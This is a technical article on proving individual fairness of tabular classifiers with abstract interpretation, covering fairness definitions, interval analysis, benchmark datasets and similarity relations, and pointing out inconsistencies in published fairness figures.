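# Certifying individual fairness as a robustness property with abstract interpretation

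## Background: individual fairness, robustness and abstract interpretation

Individual fairness requires a classifier to give similar individuals the same outcome, or outcomes that are similarly close. A classifier is a trained function that takes a description of a person and returns a label, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it". The requirement covers a very large number of possible people, most of whom appear in no dataset, so tests on recorded cases cannot prove that a classifier meets it. Abstract interpretation, a method from the static analysis of computer programs, can often provide a proof. The analyst runs the classifier's computation on a description of a whole set of inputs. If only one label comes out, this proves that everyone in the set gets that label. Researchers have built such proofs for decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks.

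### A person as a vector

The data in this field are tabular, with one row per person and one column per feature. A bank might record each credit applicant's age, loan amount, housing and sex. Suppose one applicant is 41, wants 6,000 euros, rents her home and is female. Classifiers compute with numbers, so somebody has to turn her row into a vector. The choice of encoding matters because any later proof is about the vector, and only indirectly about the woman.

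Numerical features are usually standardised by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the bank's applicants have a mean age of 35 with a standard deviation of 10, her age becomes (41 − 35)/10 = 0.6. With a mean loan of 4,000 euros and a standard deviation of 2,500, her amount becomes 0.8. Distances between people are then in standard deviations and have to be converted back to the original units to be interpreted. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) let the numerical features of similar people differ by up to 0.3, which is about 3.95 years for age in the census dataset Adult.

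Categorical features need one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature with k categories by k binary features, exactly one of which is 1. Housing, with the categories rent, own and free, becomes three columns, and her values are 1, 0, 0. Sex becomes two columns, so her whole vector is (0.6, 0.8, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0). This encoding can add many columns. In *Fairness-Aware Training of Decision Trees by Abstract Interpretation* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021), the 14 features of Adult became 103 columns. Most points in the resulting space don't correspond to any possible person. For example, no applicant can have 0.5 under "rent" and 0.5 under "own". An analysis that admits such points can report unfairness towards people who could not exist, so the fairness analyses treat one-hot columns specially.

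### Similar people, similar outcomes

The modern definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their principle is that a classifier should treat two people alike if they are alike for the task at hand. To make this exact they assume a distance d(x, y) between people. It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it is zero from a person to herself. It measures how far two people differ in what matters for this decision, so a distance suited to lending may be useless for hiring. The classifier M is randomised: it assigns each person a probability distribution over the outcomes. Given some distance D between distributions, M is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

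D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This is a Lipschitz condition, a bound on how fast outputs may change as inputs change. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose our applicant is refused the loan with probability 0.2 and gets it with probability 0.8, an output that *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also uses as an illustration. If another applicant's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, the distance between the two outputs is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The condition holds for this pair if the applicants are 0.15 apart, but if they are only 0.05 apart, it fails and the classifier is unfair.

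Most classifiers that people want to certify deterministically return a single label. Total variation between two such outputs is 0 when the labels agree and 1 when they differ, so the condition requires that any two people less than 1 apart get the same label. This is close to the form that the certification literature uses, where a pair of people either counts as similar or does not.

A classifier that refuses everybody satisfies the condition under every distance. Dwork and colleagues knew this and used fairness as a constraint, choosing the classifier with the smallest expected loss for the lender among those that satisfy it. The definition also doesn't specify the distance d. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it publicly and leave it open to revision, and they considered access to a good distance one of the hardest parts of their framework.

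Group fairness, the main alternative to individual fairness, compares averages across groups. Statistical parity requires that the same share of each group receive the loan, while other group measures compare error rates. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), a journalistic study of a risk score used in American courts, reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Anyone with a table of decisions and outcomes can compute such figures without first agreeing on which people are similar, but satisfying a group measure guarantees nothing about how a particular person is treated. Dwork and colleagues point out that a firm could reach parity by deliberately picking the unqualified members of a minority, perhaps to build a case against choosing any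 of them later. Individual fairness can also hold without parity. In their loan example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, nine-tenths of its members fall in the low-credit group, and an equal number of other people are in that group. A lender who shows the better offer only to the high-credit group treats similar people alike, yet the offer reaches a tenth of the minority and nine-tenths of everybody else. They proved that individual fairness guarantees parity between two groups only when the groups as a whole are close under d, so a system can be certified as individually fair and still have a large gap between groups.

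### Stability and robustness

The tools for proving individual fairness come from research on the robustness of neural networks. These networks are often vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly so that the output changes a lot. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) note in *Individual Fairness Revisited* that individual fairness forbids such large differences in outcome between similar inputs.

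A classifier C is stable on a set P(x) of variations on an input x if C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in the set. Ranzato and colleagues call C robust at x if it is stable there and C(x) is also the correct label. If the bank's model refuses our applicant and every small variation on her vector, although she would have repaid the loan, the model is stable there but not robust. *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines* (Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, 2024) treats the two words as synonyms. Fairness does not depend on whether the label is correct, so robustness here will mean stability under small input changes unless the correct label is also mentioned.

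The standard choice for P(x) lets every coordinate move by at most some threshold τ, which is a ball in the maximum norm, written ℓ∞. If τ = 0.3 and only the applicant's two numerical columns can move, her standardised age ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and her standardised amount from 0.5 to 1.1. This covers applicants aged 38 to 44 who want between 5,250 and 6,750 euros. A search can refute stability by finding a vector in this set with a different label, but it cannot prove stability by failing to find one, because the set contains infinitely many vectors.

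A classifier is individually fair at x when it is stable on P(x), the set of people similar to x, so robustness tools can be adapted to prove fairness. They need adapting because a change of sex switches two one-hot columns between 0 and 1, which is not a small perturbation in the ordinary sense. Fairness and robustness also differ in scope. Yeom and Fredrikson stress that Dwork's condition applies equally to every pair of points in the input space, whereas the robustness certificates they started from hold up to a radius that depends on the input. Proving stability around one applicant, or around each of a thousand, therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is fair everywhere.

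### Computing with sets of inputs

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a framework for analysing computer programs. A programmer who wants to know that a program never divides by zero cannot run it on every input, but can run it on symbolic descriptions of sets of values. A trained classifier is also a program, made of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so it can be analysed the same way.

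An abstract domain is a family of such descriptions, and each description in it is an abstract value. A concretization function, written γ, maps each abstract value to the set of actual vectors it stands for. The simplest domain in common use consists of boxes, which give each feature a lower and an upper bound. The box

h = (age ∈ [0.3, 0.9], amount ∈ [0.5, 1.1])

is an abstract value, and γ(h) is the infinite set of pairs that respect both bounds. Four numbers describe all of them.

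To push a box through a classifier, one needs an abstract counterpart for each operation that the classifier performs. Let f be an ordinary operation on two vectors and F its counterpart on abstract values. F is sound if, for all abstract values a and b,

{ f(x, y) : x ∈ γ(a), y ∈ γ(b) } ⊆ γ(F(a, b)).

The computed description covers every result that f could produce from inputs in the two sets. It may also cover other results, which makes it an over-approximation. F is complete if the two sides are always equal.

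Soundness and completeness also apply to a whole analysis. A sound analysis never certifies an unfair case, because it accounts for every reachable label. A complete analysis certifies every fair case. An analysis is complete if its starting abstract value describes the similar people exactly and every later operation is complete, since no spurious results can then enter. These conditions hold for only some models, and much of the technical work on fairness certification aims to get closer to completeness.

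On intervals, addition works bound by bound:

[0.3, 0.9] + [0.5, 1.1] = [0.8, 2.0].

Multiplication takes more care because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of the bounds. The new bounds are the smallest and largest products of a bound from the first interval and a bound from the second. For [−1, 2] × [3, 5], the four products are −3, −5, 6 and 10, so the result is [−5, 10].

Suppose the bank's model computes the score age − amount + 1 and grants the loan when the score is positive. On the box h, age − amount lies between 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8 and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Adding 1 gives the interval [0.2, 1.4], which is entirely positive. This short calculation certifies that every applicant in the box gets the loan.

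However, boxes do not record how quantities depend on each other, which is a well-known weakness. For example, if x ranges over [−c, c] for some positive c, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−2c, 2c] because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could vary separately. Pal and colleagues give this example of the dependency problem and another in which x · x evaluates to [−c², c²], although a square cannot be negative.

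For fairness, the practical effect is a false alarm. Suppose a model computes the score (age + 0.5) − age. Every applicant scores 0.5 and gets the loan. On the box h, however, the first term evaluates to [0.8, 1.4], and subtracting [0.3, 0.9] leaves [−0.1, 1.1]. Because this interval includes negative values, the analysis cannot exclude a refusal, and the case stays undecided. The example is contrived, but the layers of a neural network also reuse the same inputs, as do the products inside a nonlinear support vector machine. A richer domain can record which quantities share a source, so that the two copies of age cancel. This requires more computation, and nonlinear operations still introduce some error.

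### The recurring datasets

Experiments in this field rely on a few public datasets. Ranzato and colleagues reused the preprocessing steps of Ruoss and colleagues (standardise, one-hot encode, drop rows or columns with missing values, split into training and test sets), and the sizes below are theirs. The last column shows the test accuracy of a model that predicts the more common label for everyone.

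| Dataset | One row is | Label to predict | Columns after encoding | Training / test rows | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | a person in the 1994 US census | income above $50,000 a year | 103 | 30,162 / 15,060 | 75.4% |
| COMPAS | a defendant in Broward County, Florida | reoffending within two years | 371 | 4,222 / 1,056 | 55.6% |
| German Credit | a borrower | good or bad credit risk | 56 | 800 / 200 | 71.0% |
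| Communities and Crime | a US community | violent crime above or below the median | 147 | 1,595 / 399 | 50.4% |
| Health | a patient with insurance claims | ten-year mortality, above or below the median of an illness index | 110 | 174,732 / 43,683 | 68.0% |

A model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair under any similarity relation. On Adult, a model that always predicts a low income is 75.4% accurate and would be certified as fair for all 15,060 people in the test set. Ranzato and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is only 50% for such a model.

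The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 people, and the table has fewer because it leaves out incomplete records. The COMPAS rows come from records that ProPublica obtained on people scored in 2013 and 2014. The classifiers in the fairness papers are new models trained on those records, not the commercial COMPAS tool. ProPublica's two-year sample had 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants, and their total of 5,278 matches the number of rows in the table, which suggests that the prepared dataset keeps only these two groups. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), each row is a place, so "individual" fairness there means equal treatment of similar towns. The original task was to predict the crime rate as a number. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) still used all five datasets as fairness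 benchmarks.

German Credit has a more serious defect. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 features, one of which combines sex with marital status. Ruoss and colleagues and Ranzato and colleagues both used sex from this dataset as the attribute that should not affect the decision. But the repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release, reports severe errors in the older version's coding information. In the corrected code table, single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this feature. A proof that the decision stays the same when the feature changes is still valid for the model, but it is doubtful evidence about how the model treats men and women.

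## Restating fairness as stability over a set of similar inputs

Dwork's condition compares probability distributions for every pair of people, while a verification tool takes one set of inputs and checks whether a classifier gives all of them the same label. Ranzato and colleagues restate the condition as this kind of check in a few steps. The loan applicant from before (aged 41, asking for 6,000 euros, renting, female) serves as the example.

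### From a distance to a set of inputs

Start with a distance d. If two applicants match in housing and sex, let d(x, y) be the larger of their differences in standardised age and standardised amount. If they don't match, let it be infinite. Then choose a threshold τ and keep only one fact about each pair, namely whether its distance exceeds τ. This gives the similarity relation

S = { (x, y) : d(x, y) ≤ τ }.

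With τ = 0.4, two of the bank's applicants are similar if they are at most 4 years and 1,000 euros apart and agree in everything else. Each person x now has a similar set,

P_S(x) = { x′ : (x, x′) ∈ S }.

For our applicant it contains every female renter aged 37 to 45 who asks for between 5,000 and 7,000 euros. The classifier C is fair at x, written fair(C, x, S), if C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ with (x, x′) ∈ S. But (x, x′) ∈ S means the same as x′ ∈ P_S(x). Substituting one for the other turns the condition into the definition of stability, so

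fair(C, x, S) ⇔ C is stable on P_S(x).

Stability on this set is equivalent to fairness at x, so a proof or counterexample for one also applies to the other. The remaining difficulties are choosing S and analysing C over an infinite set.

Whether the bank's scoring model is fair at our applicant depends on τ. The model grants the loan when age − amount + 1 is positive. In her similar set, the youngest person asking for the most money has the lowest score, (0.6 − τ) − (0.8 + τ) + 1 = 0.8 − 2τ. For τ = 0.3 this is 0.2, the same lower bound as before, so the model is fair at her. For τ = 0.4 it is 0, so the model refuses the loan, and this person, a 37-year-old who wants 7,000 euros, is a counterexample.

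The similarity relation can also be defined without a distance. Ruoss and colleagues define it with a function that returns 1 for similar pairs and 0 for all others, which a regulator can write as a readable logical formula. Ranzato and colleagues also allow the classifier C to return several labels at once, because the votes in a forest of decision trees can tie. Fairness then requires similar people to receive the same set of labels, so if one person receives only "grant" and a similar person receives a tie, the pair counts as unfair.

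The original definition by Dwork and colleagues took pairs from the set of real individuals, whereas P_S(x) ranges over the whole input space, including people who have never applied to any bank. Ranzato and colleagues contrast this wider range with earlier work on fair trees, which compared each person only with the nearest rows in the dataset.

### What the threshold discards

The Lipschitz condition allows a smaller difference in outcome the more similar two people are, whereas stability over S requires the same label for everyone in S. Someone a week older than the applicant and someone 4 years older must both receive her label, but someone 4 years and a day older need not.

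For a classifier that returns a single label, this loses almost nothing. The Lipschitz condition already requires equal labels at distances below 1. After rescaling the distance to d/τ, it requires them whenever d(x, y) < τ, so it differs from S only for pairs at a distance of exactly τ, such as the applicant and the counterexample above. Ruoss and colleagues defend yes-or-no similarity on comparable grounds, since in classification two people either get the same label or they don't.

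Dropping probabilities loses more. Suppose a bank estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and lends to those at 0.5 or above. It rejects an applicant at 0.49 but accepts applicants at 0.51 and 0.99, even though the estimates may satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues note that any further processing of a randomly drawn outcome preserves their condition, but this guarantee doesn't cover a cutoff, which acts on the probability before an outcome is drawn.

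Threshold fairness lies between the Lipschitz condition and fairness with respect to S. It requires that people within a set distance of each other differ in probability by at most a set tolerance. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) discuss it in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, taking the idea from Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. Neither threshold fairness nor the Lipschitz condition implies the other. Suppose the distance is 0.4 and the tolerance is 0.1. The Lipschitz condition allows two people 0.4 apart to differ by 0.4, which exceeds the tolerance. Threshold fairness allows two people 0.01 apart to differ by 0.1, which breaks the Lipschitz condition. If the outputs are labels coded 0 and 1, any tolerance below 1 requires the same label, so threshold fairness becomes fairness with respect to S. For models that predict a number, John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) keep a tolerance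 on the output in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*.

Some authors keep the gradation by randomising the cutoff. Wu and colleagues analyse a lender who draws a cutoff r once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and lends to everyone whose probability is at least r. Applicants at 0.70 and 0.75 then get different decisions with probability only 0.05, so the Lipschitz condition holds on average over the draws. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who can change their features at a cost. It proves that for certain scoring functions a fixed cutoff cannot satisfy a Lipschitz-type condition, and identifies conditions under which a randomised cutoff does. But once a lender has drawn r = 0.72, the resulting classifier is deterministic and separates 0.70 from 0.75, and a certificate with respect to S applies to that classifier.

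### Smaller relations are easier to satisfy

If C is fair at x for a relation S, it is also fair at x for every relation S′ contained in S. To prove this, take any x′ with (x, x′) ∈ S′. Since S′ ⊆ S, the pair is also in S, and fairness for S gives C(x′) = C(x). Ranzato and colleagues call this property anti-monotonicity. A verifier can therefore reuse a proof for S for any S′ contained in S, and can reuse a counterexample for S′ as a counterexample for S.

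Restating fairness this way also gives a quick check on published figures. Ranzato and colleagues tested random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote, under a noise relation (small numerical differences), a category relation (different values of a sensitive attribute) and the union of the two. Because the union contains both of the other relations, a forest can't be fair for more inputs under the union than under either part. The Adult figures follow this rule, with 85.44% for noise, 91.71% for categories and 77.50% for the union. The Communities and Crime figures break it, with 31.83% for noise and 32.08% for the union, which is 127 and 128 of the 399 test communities.

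The likely cause is an interrupted analysis. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021), an earlier version of the work, explains that the verifier can stop at a time limit and return every label it hasn't yet excluded, which leaves a fair case unproved. The Crime forest took about 2,025 milliseconds per community under noise and 2,028 under the union, while no other forest averaged more than 3.1. If some runs hit the limit, the percentages count proofs found rather than fair cases, and the noise figure can fall below the union figure. A proof for the union is also a proof for noise, so the noise figure should be at least 128 communities, a correction that needs no further computation.

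The check works only when one relation contains the other. On the Adult dataset, Ranzato and colleagues also tried a relation whose age threshold is tighter than the noise threshold up to age 37 and looser above that age. Neither this relation nor the noise relation contains the other, so either score could be higher.

### The fairness score

To summarise a classifier in one number, Ranzato and colleagues count the people in a test set T at whom it is fair:

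fair_T,S(C) = |{ (x, y) ∈ T : fair(C, x, S) }| / |T|.

Here y is the recorded correct label. On German Credit, their random forest scores 92% under noise, or 184 of the 200 test borrowers. Ruoss and colleagues treat this share as an estimate of the probability that the model is fair at a new person drawn from the same population. A verifier reports the certified rate, which is the share of people for whom it found a proof of fairness. If the verifier is sound, this rate can't exceed the score, but it can be lower because the verifier may leave some fair cases undecided.

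The score counts each person as a yes or no, so someone with a single counterexample at the far corner of her set of similar inputs lowers it as much as someone whose label changes with the slightest change to her input.

The label y appears in the formula only because test rows include it. The score doesn't depend on whether the classifier's answers are correct. Reversing every answer of a two-label classifier doesn't change which people receive the same label as each other, so the score stays the same under every similarity relation. Reversing the German Credit forest's answers would lower its accuracy from 76.5% to 23.5%, but it would remain fair for the same 184 borrowers.

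High fairness scores therefore need to be read alongside accuracy. On the same data, a decision tree that Ranzato and colleagues trained for fairness has a score of 99.5% under noise. It has only two leaves, so it tests a single condition for each borrower. Its accuracy is 72%, one percentage point higher than giving every borrower the same answer, and its balanced accuracy is 52.5%.

### Why the condition applies to given people

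Fairness at x is a local property. Global fairness requires C(x) = C(x′) for every pair in S, which is the same as fairness at every x. John and colleagues use the global version and call a model biased if it classifies even one pair of similar valid inputs differently. Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction* that global fairness implies local fairness, but not the reverse. Almost no useful classifier can be globally fair when the similarity relation allows small numerical differences, even though global fairness looks like the natural requirement.

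Suppose that people count as similar if their ages differ by at most 4 years and everything else is equal. A 22-year-old must then get the same label as a 26-year-old, who must get the same label as a 30-year-old, and so on. After ten steps the chain reaches a 62-year-old, who must get the same label as the 22-year-old because equality is transitive, even though the two don't count as similar. A stricter threshold only makes the chain longer, to about 14,600 steps if similar people can differ in age by at most one day.

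The argument works in any number of dimensions. In a convex region, any two points can be joined by steps no longer than τ along the straight line between them. In a general connected region, some points can be reached by a chain from x. Any point within τ of a reached point is also reached, so reached and unreached points are always more than τ apart. A connected region cannot split into two such parts, so chains from x reach every point and C is constant on the region. If the bank's relation tolerates small differences in both age and amount, a globally fair model can give only one answer for each combination of housing and sex, so it would have to ignore how much money the applicant wants. Recording ages in whole years doesn't help, because only a gap wider than the threshold breaks a chain. A finite list of real people may have such gaps, but a continuous input space does not.

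Wu and colleagues prove a related result for the Lipschitz condition. A non-constant deterministic classifier on a convex set has a decision boundary with arbitrarily close points on either side. If the distance used in the condition shrinks to zero as two points approach each other, no constant multiple of it can bound the jump in output from 0 to 1.

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) draw the same conclusion about global robustness, which they say makes sense only for selected distances. They also give a common definition of global fairness, in which the two people must differ in a sensitive attribute and may differ slightly in other features. Requiring the sensitive attribute to differ doesn't stop the chains if the other features are real-valued. For example, a woman of 22 must get the same label as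 a man of 26, who must get the same label as a woman of 30. To avoid this, they require equal labels only when the network is highly confident about at least one of the two people.

Requiring the condition only at given people avoids the problem. Suppose a bank lends to everyone aged 40 or over. Under the 4-year relation, its rule is unfair at everyone from 36 up to, but not including, 44, and fair at everyone else. The fairness score depends on how many test applicants fall inside that band. Any classifier that uses age will fail for some people, so a failure near a border is weak evidence of discrimination. A score of 100% may only mean that the test set has nobody near the border.

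### Relations without chains

Under a pure category relation, two people are similar if they differ at most in sensitive attributes such as sex or race. Everyone is similar to herself, and similarity holds in both directions. If x is similar to y and y to z, then x is similar to z, because all three agree in every other feature. Similarity is therefore an equivalence relation, which divides the input space into separate classes, and a chain of similar inputs never leaves the class it starts in. If sex is the only sensitive attribute and the data record two values, each class has two members.

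Global fairness then means that all inputs in a class get the same label, so the label may depend on any attribute except the sensitive ones. A classifier that doesn't use the sensitive columns satisfies this, and it can still use age and amount. John and colleagues tested this kind of relation on a linear model trained on Adult and found a pair of inputs that refutes global fairness. The model predicted a high income for a married white professional aged 60 who worked 8 hours a week, but a low income when his race was changed to "other".

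### Which pairs a certificate covers

A certificate at x is defined over the pairs (x, x′) that include x, but it also proves that any two members of the similar set get the same label, since they all get C(x). With τ = 0.3, the proof for our applicant covers women aged 38 to 44, so it shows that the model gives the 38-year-old and the 44-year-old the same label even though they are not similar to each other.

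Conversely, if S counts each person as similar to herself, as any relation built from a distance does, then showing that all members of P_S(x) share a label proves fairness at x without computing the label at x separately. The two statements are then equivalent. Under a relation that only pairs people of different sexes, a shared label proves nothing about x, because x is outside P_S(x) and everyone in the set could share a label that she doesn't get.

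A certificate at x is not a certificate at the other members of its similar set, however. The 44-year-old in the example is also similar to a 46-year-old, whom the proof for the 41-year-old doesn't cover. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the proof does certify each member for a smaller threshold, reduced by that member's distance from x. A 42-year-old who wants the same 6,000 euros is 0.1 from the applicant in standardised age, and so gets a certificate for differences of up to 0.2. The 44-year-old is 0.3 away, the full width of the threshold, so she gets no margin. Under an equivalence relation, all members of a class have the same similar set, so a proof at one of them is a proof at every other.

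## Defining the similarity relation: noise, category changes and their combinations

Ruoss and colleagues proposed five similarity relations for their experiments on neural networks. Ranzato and colleagues adopted four of them for decision trees, and Pal and colleagues adopted three for support vector machines. The papers give conflicting formulas for one of the relations, and some of the thresholds they give in years or grade points are wrong.

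### Small numerical differences

Let N be the set of numerical columns that may vary. Under the noise relation, x and y are similar if

|xᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ τ for every i in N, and xᵢ = yᵢ for every other i.

Two people are similar if they differ only by small amounts in the numerical columns in N. The tolerance τ applies to each of these columns separately, so a difference in one column doesn't reduce the difference allowed in another. With τ = 0.3, someone who is 3 years older than the bank's applicant but otherwise identical is similar to her, and so is someone 3 years older who also wants 750 euros more.

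Ruoss et al. and Ranzato et al. both set τ to 0.3 on standardised data. Multiplying a threshold by the column's standard deviation converts it to real units, so their figure of 3.95 years for Adult implies a standard deviation of about 13.2 years.

Pal and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05, which they describe as a 5% change in data scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ages in German Credit run from 19 to 75, according to the dataset repository OpenML, so 5% of the range is 2.8 years. However, they also write that they preprocessed the data as Ruoss and colleagues did, which would mean standardising it. On standardised data, 0.05 is about 0.66 years of age in Adult. Either way, their noise relation differs from the one used for the trees and the neural networks, so fairness rates under the two can't be compared directly.

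Another drawback of scaling by the range is that it depends on two extreme records. If German Credit contained a single borrower aged 95, the 5% tolerance would grow from 2.8 to 3.8 years for everybody, whereas the standard deviation of the thousand ages would barely change.

### Changes of category

Let K be the set of one-hot columns that encode the sensitive attributes. Under the category relation, x and y are similar if

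xᵢ = yᵢ for every i outside K.

Two people are similar if they match in every column outside K. The analyst chooses the columns in K, such as sex or race, and these may hold any valid combination of categories, so there is no threshold to convert.

The table gives the published choices, along with those for a relation with two age or grade thresholds, explained below. Ruoss and colleagues use the Law School dataset in addition to the five datasets described earlier. It holds application records from 25 American law schools, and the task is to predict whether a student passes the bar exam.

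| Dataset | Attributes that may change | Conditional relation (thresholds in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex | age: 0.2 up to 37, 0.4 above |
| COMPAS | race | none |
| Communities and Crime | state | none |
| German Credit | sex | age: 0.2 up to 33, 0.4 above |
| Health | sex and age group | none |
| Law School | race and sex | grade average: 0.4 below 3.4, 0.2 above |

The similarity relation treats age differently in the Adult and Health datasets. In Adult, age is a number, and similar people may differ by about 4 years. Health records age in bands, and the relation treats it as a sensitive attribute, so a patient in the youngest band must get the same mortality prediction as an otherwise identical patient in the oldest.

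When K covers several attributes, the formula allows all of them to change together. A white man in the Law School dataset is therefore similar to a black woman with the same record, as well as to a white woman and a black man. The set of similar individuals grows quickly with the number of attributes. Pal and colleagues give the example of three categorical features with five values each, which have 5³ = 125 combinations. If only one feature could change at a time, there would be 1 + 3 × 4 = 13.

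### One kind of change, or both at once

The combined relation allows numerical noise and category changes, and here the papers' definitions differ. Ruoss and colleagues use a conjunction. In their example, x and y are similar if all categorical features except race are equal and all numerical features differ by at most the threshold. Race and the numbers can therefore change in the same comparison. Ranzato and colleagues instead write the relation as a union,

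S_noise ∪ S_cat,

and Pal and colleagues write "S_noise or S_cat", which is the same thing. Read literally, a similar person may differ in the numbers or in the sensitive attributes, but not in both.

For example, suppose a lender computes the score n + 0.25c, where n is a standardised numerical feature and c is 1 for men and 0 for women. The lender approves positive scores and refuses the rest. A woman with n = −0.5 scores −0.5 and is refused. The noise threshold is 0.3.

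- If only n changes, the best she can reach is −0.2, still a refusal.
- If only c changes, the score is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, also a refusal.
- If both change, the score is −0.2 + 0.25 = +0.05, and the lender approves.

The classifier is fair at her under the union and unfair under the conjunction, where a man with n = −0.2 is the counterexample.

The starting set of the analysis determines which version of the similarity relation a verifier checks. The usual starting set is the product of a box for the numerical features and a set of categories, here [−0.8, −0.2] × {0, 1}. It contains every pairing of a value of n with a value of c, so it allows noise and a category change at the same time. The union of noise-only and category-only changes is smaller, containing all the women with n between −0.8 and −0.2 but only one man, with n = −0.5. No product of a box and a category set equals this union,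 because any product that contains the woman at −0.2 and the man at −0.5 also contains the man at −0.2.

An analysis that starts from the product is sound for the union, since it covers more people than it has to. But it isn't complete. In the example it can't certify the woman, although the classifier is fair at her under the union. Anyone who wants the union can run two analyses, one for noise and one for categories, because the classifier is fair at x under the union exactly when it is fair at x under each part separately.

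Despite their formulas, the tree and support vector machine papers appear to check simultaneous changes. Ranzato and colleagues describe abstract values that are products of this kind, and they explain their formula as letting the numerical attributes differ slightly while the other attributes are equal "except some categorical features". Pal and colleagues start from noise on all the chosen numerical attributes together with every value of the category, and add up the effects of both on the score.

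The paper's results for a linear support vector machine on German Credit show that its combined relation allows noise and category changes to occur together. Of the 200 test borrowers, 25 fail under noise and 11 under category changes, so at most 36 could fail if the relation were a union of the two. The paper reports 37 failures, and its search found an actual counterexample for each. At least one borrower must therefore get a different label only when sex and the numerical attributes change together.

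The difference can affect many more people than one borrower. For an ordinary network on Health, Ruoss and colleagues certify 75.4% of patients under noise, 64.1% under category changes and 24.7% under the combination. If the same network produced all three figures, they would have certified at least 75.4 + 64.1 − 100 = 39.5% under the union of the first two relations. However, the reported accuracies differ by a tenth of a percentage point, so the noise figure may come from a separately trained network.

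A certificate for the combined relation should therefore state whether both changes may occur at once. A certificate that allows both at once also covers the union, but one for the union alone does not cover the man at −0.2.

### Thresholds that depend on the person

A fixed tolerance may be too loose for some people and too strict for others. The conditional relation picks one numerical feature i and a cut point t, and uses a different noise relation on each side:

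S_cond = { (x, y) ∈ S₁ : xᵢ ≤ t and yᵢ ≤ t } ∪ { (x, y) ∈ S₂ : xᵢ > t and yᵢ > t }.

For the Adult dataset, t is the median age of 37. Up to that age, people are similar if their ages differ by at most 0.2 standard deviations, or 2.63 years. Above it, the tolerance is 0.4 standard deviations, or 5.26 years. These figures are consistent with the 3.95 years for a threshold of 0.3 standard deviations.

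The published age conversions for German Credit are too small by a factor of at least two. Both papers that use this relation convert 0.2 and 0.4 into 0.24 and 0.47 years, which implies that borrowers' ages have a standard deviation of about 1.2 years. The ages run from 19 to 75, with a median of 33 according to the papers and a mean that OpenML rounds to 36. The mean and median of any set of numbers differ by at most one standard deviation, so the standard deviation must be at least 2.5 years even if the unrounded mean is as low as 35.5.

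The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. With a standard deviation of 11.8 years, 0.2 and 0.4 would convert to 2.36 and 4.72 years, which round to the published digits. The verifiers work in standardised units, so a conversion error would not affect the proofs, but it would seriously mislead readers. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists only categorical and integer features for this dataset, so a tolerance of 0.24 years would not make a borrower similar to anyone with a different recorded age.

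The Law School figures contain a similar error. Ruoss and colleagues convert a threshold of 0.4 into 0.1694 grade points and a threshold of 0.2 into 0.847, but the second figure should be half the first, or 0.0847. On the usual American scale, which ends at 4.0, a tolerance of 0.847 would make all students above the cut point of 3.4 similar to each other.

The formula also means that no pair on opposite sides of t is ever similar. In Adult, the similar set of a 36-year-old runs from 33.37 to 37, and that of a 38-year-old runs from just above 37 to 43.26. A classifier that predicts a high income for everyone over 37 and a low income for everyone else therefore satisfies this relation, although it separates a 37-year-old from a 38-year-old. Under ordinary noise, chains of similar people make global fairness very restrictive. The cut breaks these chains, but at an age that the analyst chose.

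### Similar rank within a group

The quantile relation compares people by their standing within their own group. Ruoss and colleagues use it only on Law School, following earlier work by Lahoti and colleagues. They divide students into two groups, white students and all others, and rank each group by grade average. If g(x) is a student's group and r(x) the rank within it, the relation is

S_quant = { (x, y) : g(x) ≠ g(y) and |r(x) − r(y)| < 24 }.

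Two students can be similar even if their grades are far apart, if they rank about the same within their groups. The aim is to counter the subordination of one social group to another.

This relation differs from the others in two ways that affect a proof. First, it pairs students only across groups, so a student is not in her own set of similar students and a verifier has to check her label separately. Second, it depends on a reference population. Under noise, two people's vectors are enough to decide whether they are similar, but this relation also requires everyone else's grades, so admitting new students can change who is similar to whom.

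Ruoss and colleagues don't say whether the 24 counts places or some finer division of the group. If it counts places, it is nearly 5% of a group of 500 but about 0.5% of a group of 5,000. Students far down the larger group would then have no counterpart in the smaller one, so any classifier would count as fair for them.

### Choosing features and thresholds

Anyone adapting these relations must decide which numerical features may vary. The example formula of Ruoss and colleagues lets all of them vary. The other two papers define noise for any chosen subset, but don't list the subsets used for their results. A new certificate should list the features it allows to vary, since a proof that varies only age is much weaker than one that also varies income and loan amount.

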